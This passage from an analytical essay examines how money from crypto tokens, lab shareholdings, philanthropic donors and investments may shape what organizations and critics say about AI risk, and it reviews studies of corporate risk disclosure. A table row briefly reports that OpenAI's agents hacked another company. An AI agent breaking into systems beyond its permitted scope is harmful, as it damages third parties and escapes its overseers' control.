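The payoff model also predicted that a token project would keep quiet about harms from its own service, such as loss of privacy. World departs slightly from this by advertising privacy as a strength in response to investigations of how it handles people's data. Regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain, among others, have investigated it. Traina told Birchall that he detests the word "scan" because the Orb takes a photograph and then destroys it. It is hard for a company under investigation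 to stay silent, and the model should have included that.

### Tokens against concentrated AI

Traina also says that systems for proving identity shouldn't belong only to governments or large technology companies. Other crypto projects make the same argument about AI itself. Their networks pay people in tokens for supplying models, data or computing power, and the tokens should gain value if customers come to fear depending on OpenAI or Google.

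Bittensor's white paper, *BitTensor: A Peer-to-Peer Intelligence Market*, argued that "markets could help us efficiently produce machine intelligence". Supporters now often present the network as a defense against corporate control of AI instead. Bittensor reserved no tokens for founders or investors. It releases its token, TAO, only as payment for work on the network, up to a limit of 21 million. This still favored early participants. At the original rate of 7,200 TAO a day, someone who earned a tenth of the rewards in the first year would have collected about 263,000 TAO, or 1.25% of the maximum supply.

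Illia Polosukhin, who co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, started NEAR as an AI company. NEAR soon switched to building a general-purpose blockchain and created a billion tokens in 2020, of which 14% went to core contributors and 12% to a public sale. After ChatGPT's release, NEAR returned to AI and began promoting "user-owned AI" as the alternative to models that a few corporations control. As with World, the token came before the present emphasis. But so did Polosukhin's work on AI, which would have given him views about who should own the technology even without a token.

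The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance formed in 2024, when three projects agreed to merge their tokens. Of 2.63 billion new tokens, about 44% were for holders of Fetch.ai's token, 33% for holders of SingularityNET's and 23% for holders of Ocean Protocol's. Ocean left in October 2025, and Fetch.ai's chief executive accused it of selling tokens meant for the community, which Ocean denied. Evidently, a few organizations can still hold, and fight over, much of the money in a decentralized AI network.

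People who hold tokens that fund decentralized AI have a financial reason to say little about loss of control. A network that no one owns is hard to switch off. This reassures people who fear corporations, but it would also make a dangerous AI harder to stop. Still, the history of SingularityNET's founder, Ben Goertzel, suggests that people can emphasize corporate control over loss of control for reasons other than money. Goertzel published an essay in 2010 disputing the argument that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, and co-wrote a 2012 paper on making open-source AI friendly to people. SingularityNET didn't sell its first tokens until 2017, so token investors can't have created his opinions, though they may well have amplified them.

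### Crypto money for dangers no token addresses

Some of the largest gifts from crypto funded work on catastrophic risk that did nothing for the donor's token. In 2020 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent half of its supply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, without asking him. In May 2021 he gave much of it away, including about $665 million worth to the Future of Life Institute. Fear that AI might cause human extinction gives people no more reason to use Shiba Inu, and it doesn't obviously benefit ether, Ethereum's currency, which made up most of Buterin's own wealth.

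Buterin had already donated about $764,000 in ether in 2017 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute had also been warning about advanced AI for years before his gift, so he seems to have chosen it for its views rather than changed them. His later writing fits somewhat better with the idea that people with a stake in crypto emphasize AI risks that crypto might address. In a 2023 essay, he warned of both extinction and concentrated power, and recommended decentralized technologies, the field in which he made his money.

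The FTX Future Fund is a less clear-cut exception. Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the crypto exchange FTX financed it from February 2022, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety among its priorities. FTX had a token, FTT, but its value depended on the exchange's business, not on beliefs about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI at 15%, assuming that someone built such AI by 2070, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would drastically change this estimate in either direction. A donor that relied on public fear of AI would have had little reason to pay for arguments that the danger was small.

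FTX collapsed that November, before the contest's deadline, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The philanthropy may have helped him look trustworthy while he was misusing customers' money. He also had a financial stake in AI, though not through a token. FTX and its sister trading firm had invested $500 million in Anthropic in spring 2022, and the bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

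## The stakes of safety donors, nonprofits and critics

Much of the money for warning about catastrophic AI risk, and some of the money for dismissing those warnings, comes from people who own or used to own shares in the labs. Safety groups and skeptics have both accused the labs of letting money shape their message, but most of these accusers have a conflict of interest too.

### Who pays for work on catastrophic risk

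The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

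The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who want grants, compares the main donors. Many of its figures are estimates, and its 2025 figure for Coefficient is somewhat higher than Coefficient's own. The table adds where each donor's money comes from.

| Donor | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
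| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and his wife, Wendy |

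Coefficient's share of the money from all donors in the bulletin falls from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, although the bulletin may count some money twice. One reason is the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a financial stake because it gets richer when OpenAI does. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, also runs the team that makes the foundation's AI safety grants.

### Donors who own shares in labs

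Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and FTX invested a year later. Moskovitz and Tallinn had already been paying for work on AI risk for years, so their Anthropic shares can't have caused their original concern. Coefficient also has personal ties to the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic.

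In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They have not said which nonprofit. If it spends the proceeds on AI safety, the groups it funds will still benefit when Anthropic's share price rises.

The same goes for the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price. If the shares fell 10% below that price, the founders would lose $2.8 billion of what they plan to keep, and charities would lose $11.2 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

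Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 2% of that went to AI safety, it would be $800 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth.

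Donors may give less than that, or give it to other causes. The historian Benjamin Soskis told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a joint donation in 2026 that went to farm animals.

### What a safety group gains from alarm, and what it may avoid

Coefficient says it is spending faster mainly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, and because it wants safety organizations to be large enough to use new donors' money well. A grantee that found strong evidence that powerful AI was decades away would therefore weaken one reason for its own grant. Coefficient adds that most of the work would be worth doing anyway, so the grantee might not lose all its funding. But Redwood Research, a technical research lab, is due to receive more than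 $70 million over two years, and few such labs could quickly replace that much money.

Safety advocates can also have a financial stake in concern about AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers. The center's political arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers do more safety testing. When critics pointed this out in July 2024, Hendrycks said he would give up his shares. He kept supporting the bill, which suggests the shares weren't his reason for backing it, though he also had a reputation to protect.

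Donors who own shares in an AI lab may prefer to fund testing and alignment research, which can make the lab look responsible, rather than efforts to halt AI development, since a halt would probably cut the lab's value. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer published her accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that little of the employees' money will reach PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants a halt.

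| Group | Relation to the labs | Money | Policy on money from labs or their staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Wants a halt | None from Coefficient, according to Elmore | Not known |
| MIRI | Wants a halt | Crypto donors, including Vitalik Buterin; Open Philanthropy in earlier years | None published on lab employees' donations |
| Future of Life Institute | Called for a pause in 2023 | Mainly Buterin's gift of about $665 million | Not known |
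| Redwood Research | Helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they hacked another company | Coefficient, over $70 million in two years | Not known |
| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | Coefficient, $68 million in three years | Accepts money from labs |
| METR | Tests labs' models and reviews their safety claims | Donations | Refuses money from AI companies and their executives |

In this small group, Coefficient is now giving large sums to organizations that work with labs or measure what they do, while the organizations that want a halt have relied more on crypto money. We would expect this pattern if Elmore's accusation were true. But Coefficient may think that campaigning for a halt won't work, or that it would make safety researchers lose their access to the labs. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion, cites Elmore as saying that funders fear losing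 influence inside AI companies, which they could fear even if they owned no shares.

Tallinn is the best evidence against a simple link between owning equity and being wary of a halt. He owns Anthropic shares, yet he co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its letter calling for a pause. His stated priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, committees that could veto it, and off-switches. He has described his approach as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He will have less to give if the restrictions he pays for succeed, so he is supporting them against his own financial interest, although he would still be very rich.

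Redwood's case is weak evidence about Coefficient's motives, because Redwood investigated OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. An equally tough investigation of Anthropic by a Coefficient grantee would be more informative.

### Paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes the findings. The three senators leading on AI legislation under then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. The arrangement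 was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

The nonprofit at the center of the dispute was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to get started, and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Horizon argues that legislators need people who understand technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes its aim as building a pipeline of tech-savvy public servants. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money and works with groups across the political spectrum, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors.

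Refusing corporate money does not fully answer the charge, because Moskovitz still owned part of Anthropic in 2023, so a lab's shareholder was helping to pay for advice to the people who might regulate labs. It is unclear whether the fellows changed anything. Senators who asked for an AI fellow were probably already interested in AI, and nobody has compared their bills with those of senators who wanted a fellow and didn't get one.

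Technology companies did much the same. Microsoft, Google and others had supported AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to a later Politico report relayed by the Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. More recently, Sludge's *AI lobbyists are flying congressional staffers around the country on luxury trips* (2026) reports that a nonprofit full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has paid for congressional staff to tour AI companies in San Francisco and London.

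In 2023 critics said that Open Philanthropy's money protected the labs, but by 2025 a lab was saying that money from safety donors paid for attacks on it. After NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it, OpenAI complained that the reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell's donors include Coefficient and the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the article. NBC added a disclosure to the story.

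Tarbell replied that it never directs its fellows' coverage and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient said it has no say in coverage either. Neither reply addresses the donor's choice of which reporting to fund. A donor who wants more reporting on AI risk can get it by paying for more AI reporters, without directing what they write. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, credits the fellows with real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an outside group with a viewpoint.

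### The skeptics' investments

Marc Andreessen accuses AI companies of stirring up fear to get a cartel, but he has invested in several companies that might belong to it. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has backed OpenAI, xAI and the French lab Mistral, and he sits on Meta's board. Strict rules might raise the value of the firm's stake in OpenAI but hurt the many startups in its portfolio. The firm has also invested in Anduril and bought World's token, so it stands to gain from fear of China and of bots. Andreessen mocks the danger of losing control of AI, which fits worst with this portfolio. But he has praised new technology for most of his career, so he might well hold the same opinion if his investments were different.

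Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. He worked for Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 until late 2025. Meta gave its models away and would have suffered from rules on open releases, so his reassurances suited his employer. But he also said repeatedly that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, which didn't suit Meta because it was spending billions of dollars on them. He now has his own company, AMI Labs, which is trying a different method and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. His opinion of language models now helps him promote the company, but he held it before he had a financial reason to.

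Andrew Ng's AI Fund builds and invests in startups, for which heavy regulation would be expensive, and he also sells courses to people who want to work in AI. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, about three years before the fund existed, although he was then chief scientist of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. He joined the board of Amazon, which owns a large stake in Anthropic, in 2024. Ng accuses labs of exaggerating danger to impress investors, even though that practice, if it works, makes Amazon richer.

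If Sam Altman's 2015 posts count as evidence that he sincerely feared AI before he had a lab, Ng's remark should also count as evidence that he sincerely didn't fear it before he had a fund. But none of these people was poor or unconnected to the industry when he formed his view, so early statements can only show that the present stake didn't create the belief.

### Who pays for work on present harms

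Groups that study discrimination, surveillance and fraud get their money from foundations or technology companies. Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. The Partnership on AI began in 2016 with money from Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the partnership changed how its corporate members behaved.

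Foundations spend much less on present harms than safety donors spend on catastrophe. The European AI & Society Fund gave out €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2026 average about that much per day. A fairer comparison is with Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. Neither figure includes what companies spend on their own fairness and privacy teams, which may be much higher.

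The gap gives these groups a reason to resent talk of extinction, whether or not it distracts anyone. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's employer, AlgorithmWatch, competes with safety groups for donors and politicians' time, so it would gain if people accepted his argument that the industry uses talk of extinction as a diversion. Foundation money is also partly tied to the technology industry. One of the ten foundations in Humanity AI is Mozilla, whose income comes mostly from Google's payments for being the default search engine in Firefox.

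Company money may also steer some of these groups toward harms that engineers can fix, as Abdalla and Abdalla argue it has at universities. Comparing what company-funded and foundation-funded groups publish about the same product would help test this.

### Who says where the money comes from

Coefficient publishes a database of its grants but leaves some out, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* couldn't find a total for the missing AI safety grants. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Tarbell refuses money from frontier AI companies and, at present, from their employees. Like MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the research nonprofit FAR AI have no published policy on donations from lab employees.

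Epoch AI accepts money from AI labs. In December 2024, just as OpenAI was announcing a record score on FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Readers needed to know about the funding when they judged the score, even though it didn't make the problems any easier.

These policies will matter more once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. The company's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. A nonprofit that takes such donations owns no shares and may technically meet that standard, but its budget would still depend on Anthropic's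 share price. METR's rule covers executives and close working contacts, so it might still allow a gift from an ordinary engineer.

### Whether anyone has no stake

When Tani asked a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media about the Tarbell fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved. People who know a lot about AI have usually worked for a lab, taken a grant, advised a fund or built a reputation on one view of its risks. Even a professor who has done none of these probably has a pension that owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft.

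The stakes differ greatly in size. The founders' pledge implies that Anthropic's seven founders hold an average of about $20 billion each in its shares. A safety researcher at a nonprofit mostly has a salary to lose, and could often earn more by joining a lab. The failure of one lab would barely affect the value of the professor's pension.

These stakes also differ in direction, which is more useful to a listener. Elmore's organization benefits when people are alarmed about AI, and Andreessen's startups benefit when they aren't. A donor with lab shares may gain from moderate alarm but lose if AI development is halted. When people with opposing stakes agree on a fact, money is a poor explanation for their agreement. For example, Jensen Huang's admission that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled did more to settle the point than further statements from Anthropic could have.

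## What comparisons across many organizations show

A writer who picks individual executives as examples can find support for the claim that money shapes warnings about AI, or for the opposite claim. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the organizations first and then recording what all of them say. Two studies have done this with large companies, and another has counted the arguments that appear in news about AI regulation.

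### What large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms about AI and its dangers. A language model compared each matching passage with a list of 24 risks, and a person then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. Of the top 100 companies, 32% had acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 had acknowledged none.

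The table covers eight of the 24 risks. The last column comes from a survey of 272 AI risk experts, who judged how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took new precautions.

| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it | Developers of general-purpose AI among them | Experts' estimate of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
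| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 46% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 8% | 47% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The experts thought severe harm was about as likely from misalignment as from discrimination, but the developers were more than five times as likely to acknowledge discrimination as misalignment. Across all the expert-rated risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. Companies evidently don't choose which risks to mention based on how severe these experts think they are.

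The developers' percentages come from only 13 companies. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, so two more companies acknowledging misalignment would have doubled its 15%. Few of the 13 are frontier labs. The sample includes AMD, Salesforce and China Mobile, and only Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba had general-purpose models as their main role in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were not listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample, so the study leaves out the labs whose warnings of extinction started the argument.

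The choice of documents probably matters as much as the choice of companies. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, which describe a model and its test results, as well as speeches and interviews that the company hadn't published as its official position. Companies' research emphasizes quite different risks from their annual reports. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate AI research concentrates on alignment and on testing before release, and pays less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. The same company could appear to be most concerned with discrimination in one set of documents and with alignment in another.

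The study also doesn't measure emphasis, because a company that mentions discrimination once and misalignment 50 times counts equally as acknowledging both. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample help fund the researchers' institute. Saeri and colleagues say no funder influenced the results.

Companies also tend not to mention catastrophic risks in documents written for investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 American companies filed for 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. The researchers also hand-coded 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. An average report had 11 sentences about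 legal risks from AI, eight about competition, five about risks to society and two about reputation. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic's prospectus has since described at length.

American law requires these reports to cover only risks that matter to the company or its investors, so an omission is weak evidence of what executives believe. The wording is more informative. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the big technology firms often attributed AI's harms to other people's misuse or faulty data and rarely acknowledged their own role. Meta, for example, warned that it might not control how third parties use AI. This fits the view that companies have a financial incentive to play down danger, although a cautious lawyer would write the same warning even if the company's executives were very worried about AI.

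### Dangers that threaten the company

Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks that threatened their own line of business. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale. Among the top 100 companies, each additional point was associated with a 7.4-percentage-point higher chance that a company acknowledged the risk (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). Among banks and other financial companies, 52% acknowledged the risk of fraud, compared with 8% of a group made up mostly of miners, builders and manufacturers. Two thirds of media, software and telecom companies acknowledged that AI might devalue human creativity. That risk category includes copyright, and Disney, for instance, told investors that the law might not protect works made with AI.

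These results partly support the view that each organization emphasizes the risk its product addresses. Banks don't usually sell fraud protection, but they lose money to fraud. As with the cybersecurity companies, expertise could explain the pattern just as well as financial stakes. Even companies in the most vulnerable sectors failed to acknowledge 77% of the risks they were most exposed to.

Some of the categories also combine companies with opposite interests. PepsiCo and Google both count under weapons and cyberattacks, PepsiCo because it told investors that hackers might use AI against it, and Google because its own models might help hackers. PepsiCo loses nothing by mentioning the danger, while Google is admitting a possible fault in its product. Anyone testing whether money affects emphasis would need to separate these two kinds of disclosure.

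The payoff model predicted that chip and cloud companies would warn about dependence on a few foreign AI suppliers. None of the 25 companies that supply AI infrastructure acknowledged concentration of power, the closest category. But Jensen Huang warned about such dependence in a speech, and the study mostly excluded speeches, so this is a weak test of the prediction.

### Whether extinction talk is the industry's main tool

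If AI companies mainly used warnings of extinction to shape regulation, those warnings should appear in news about disputes over AI law. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 methods companies can use to gain influence over their regulators, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing laws. Reuters published 75 of the articles between October 2023 and March 2025, around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a forum where researchers had been sharing examples.

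The researchers found 249 instances of these methods. They also paraphrased any arguments that articles reported in defense of the companies' behavior, and found at least one in 49 articles. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind in an AI race, came next, followed by appeals to competitiveness. The researchers sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which is about extinction.

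This is good evidence against the claim that extinction talk is the industry's *main* tool. It also fits the record on California's SB 1047, whose opponents mostly talked about innovation and the cost of compliance. Critics who say the whole industry relies on extinction talk are probably generalizing from a few famous lab heads.

The more modest claim that a few labs use such warnings alongside other methods could still be true. The list of 27 methods includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, so a coder who saw a warning as a tactic could record it only as hype, or as an argument in the notes. The Reuters articles all had titles containing words such as "regulation", "policy", "summit" or a company's name, so they would not have included a magazine profile of a frightened chief executive. Kayser-Bril also thinks that talk of extinction is effective because it crowds out other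 subjects, an effect that an article about lobbying would not show.

Extinction doesn't dominate news coverage of AI risk in general, either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries from 2022 to 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. But every mention counts equally in this ranking, and one front-page story about extinction may influence a minister more than 100 reports of chatbot mistakes.

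Birhane and colleagues count lobbying even if it leads to a good law, so their figure of 249 is not a count of captured laws. Two people coded each article. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same methods for 21 articles and had no methods in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared with one another and in 3% of the Reuters articles. People who collect examples of corporate influence will naturally pass on the striking ones, so a study based only on shared articles would have made lobbying look far more common in the news than it was.

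Groups that work on present harms also have financial stakes. The funders of Birhane's lab, for example, include the MacArthur Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund.

### Why these counts don't measure the effect of funding

None of the three studies compares organizations by where their money comes from. The two company studies cover only businesses that have sold shares or other securities to investors, so they include no donation-funded charities or token projects. The news study records what companies did and how they justified it, but not how their funding sources differed.

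Adding a column for funding would not solve the problem, because of confounders, which are third factors that affect both where an organization gets its money and which dangers it talks about. Suppose that organizations working on hiring software give discrimination 60% of their emphasis and all others give it 20%, regardless of who funds them. If eight of ten company-funded groups work on hiring software but only two of ten foundation-funded groups do, the company-funded groups will average 52% and the foundation-funded groups 28%. Company funding would appear to add 24 points of emphasis on discrimination even though it had no effect.

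Existing law is a likely confounder in the company studies. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests, as an untested guess, that companies prioritize risks such as discrimination and harmful content because regulations already cover them. If so, the developers' 85% may reflect discrimination law more than how they make money, although a company that wants to avoid fines is also protecting its income.

Time is another confounding factor. In 2024, 26% of the companies that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied listed AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business. By then, ChatGPT had come out and the SEC had been warning companies to describe AI honestly. A researcher who followed one company before and after a funding deal in 2023 would probably have found it saying more about AI's dangers afterward, whatever the deal was.

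Birhane and colleagues state that their results don't establish correlations or causes. That caution is easy to overlook. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes a comment on the findings that no causal link can be drawn between attempts at capture and citizens losing their say, but that one "certainly seems to hint at" the other.

Funding is not especially hard to record. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses the sponsors named in acknowledgements to compare papers funded by big technology companies with papers that had public funding or none. It measures how often the papers are cited, not which risks they discuss, but researchers could code the same kind of papers for risks.

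### A study that could measure it

The best evidence would come from organizations whose funding changed on a known date. Suppose a foundation that fears losing control of AI makes its first grants to ten nonprofits that work on AI policy. A researcher could proceed like this:

1. Choose ten similar nonprofits that didn't get a grant, before reading anything that either group has said. The best choices are groups that applied and narrowly missed, because they wanted the money too.
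2. Publish a prediction. For example, the funded groups' emphasis on loss of control will rise by at least five percentage points more than the other groups' emphasis in the year after the grants. The earlier table of predictions for labs, chip makers and others could supply more of these.
3. Collect every public statement about AI danger from two years before the groups applied, in case they changed their message to win a grant, until a year after the decision. Reports should be compared with reports and speeches with speeches.
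4. Remove names, dates and mentions of funders, then have two people independently assign each statement to a danger. They should publish how often they agreed before discussing it.
5. Compare how much each group's emphasis changed.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the average emphasis on loss of control:

| Nonprofits | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
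| Ten that got a grant | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Ten that did not | 20% | 22% | 27% |

After the grants, the funded groups' emphasis rose by 15 points and the other groups' by five. Subtracting five points for the effect of the news, as in the earlier example of a lab's defense contract, leaves ten points as the effect of the grants. That is twice the predicted effect, and a newspaper might well report that donors are paying groups to raise alarm.

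### How selection would still mislead

The foundation may instead have picked these ten groups because they were already moving toward its concerns. The earlier columns show that the funded groups' emphasis was rising by ten points a year before the grants, while the other groups' emphasis rose by two. At that pace, the funded groups would have reached 40% without a grant. The other groups' yearly rise also grew from two points to five, so adding three points for the news gives 43%. The funded groups actually reached 45%, which leaves only two points for the money to explain, so the prediction failed.

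Even the two points depend on assuming that trends continue in a straight line. Matching the groups' past statements perfectly wouldn't settle whether a grant caused a change in emphasis either, because a donor learns things from an application that the public can't see. A nonprofit might tell the foundation that it plans to hire an expert on loss of control next spring. Its emphasis on that risk would then jump just after the grant, even though it had planned the hire before receiving the money.

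Closures can also make funding appear to change what groups emphasize when no group has changed. Suppose ten groups receive a grant and ten don't, and each set gives loss of control an average of 25% of its emphasis. Among the unfunded groups, three give it 60% and seven give it 10%. If those three close because they didn't get the grant, the unfunded average falls to 10%, and the funded groups appear to have gained 15 points from the money even though they stayed at 25%. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only the same groups before and after. But the closures would still change what the public hears, so the study should separately report how many statements about each danger all 20 groups made in total.

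A lottery would deal with selection. The foundation could fund its clear favorites, reject the weak applications and draw lots among the rest. The winners and losers of the draw would then differ only by chance, including in any private plans. Few funders would like doing this, but they would give up little, since they have no strong preference among these applicants.

But the lottery would need a lot of applicants. If a nonprofit issues only 20 warnings a year, one unusual month can easily shift its emphasis by ten points. If the change in emphasis typically varies by about 12 points from group to group for reasons unrelated to money, a study would need roughly 90 winners and 90 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Several funders would have to pool their draws over several years to reach that number. University researchers would be easier to study than nonprofits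 because there are so many more of them and their papers usually name their sponsors.

Without a lottery for funding, the next best evidence comes from funding that stops for reasons unrelated to what the recipients said. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, groups lost money that its Future Fund had promised them. If the fund's money had been shaping their message, they should then have moved away from its concerns more than similar groups with other donors did. The comparison is needed because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and everybody's message changed. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because some groups could have turned to other donors with the same concerns, and people who adopt a view while somebody is paying them may keep it after the payments stop.

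Researchers can't randomly assign defense contracts or stock market listings, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. A researcher could instead publish a prediction before each new deal at these labs and count how many come true over several years. If each prediction had a 50% chance of coming true anyway, at least nine out of ten would be correct by luck only about 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the deals are independent, but they aren't fully independent because the labs react to the same news and to one another.
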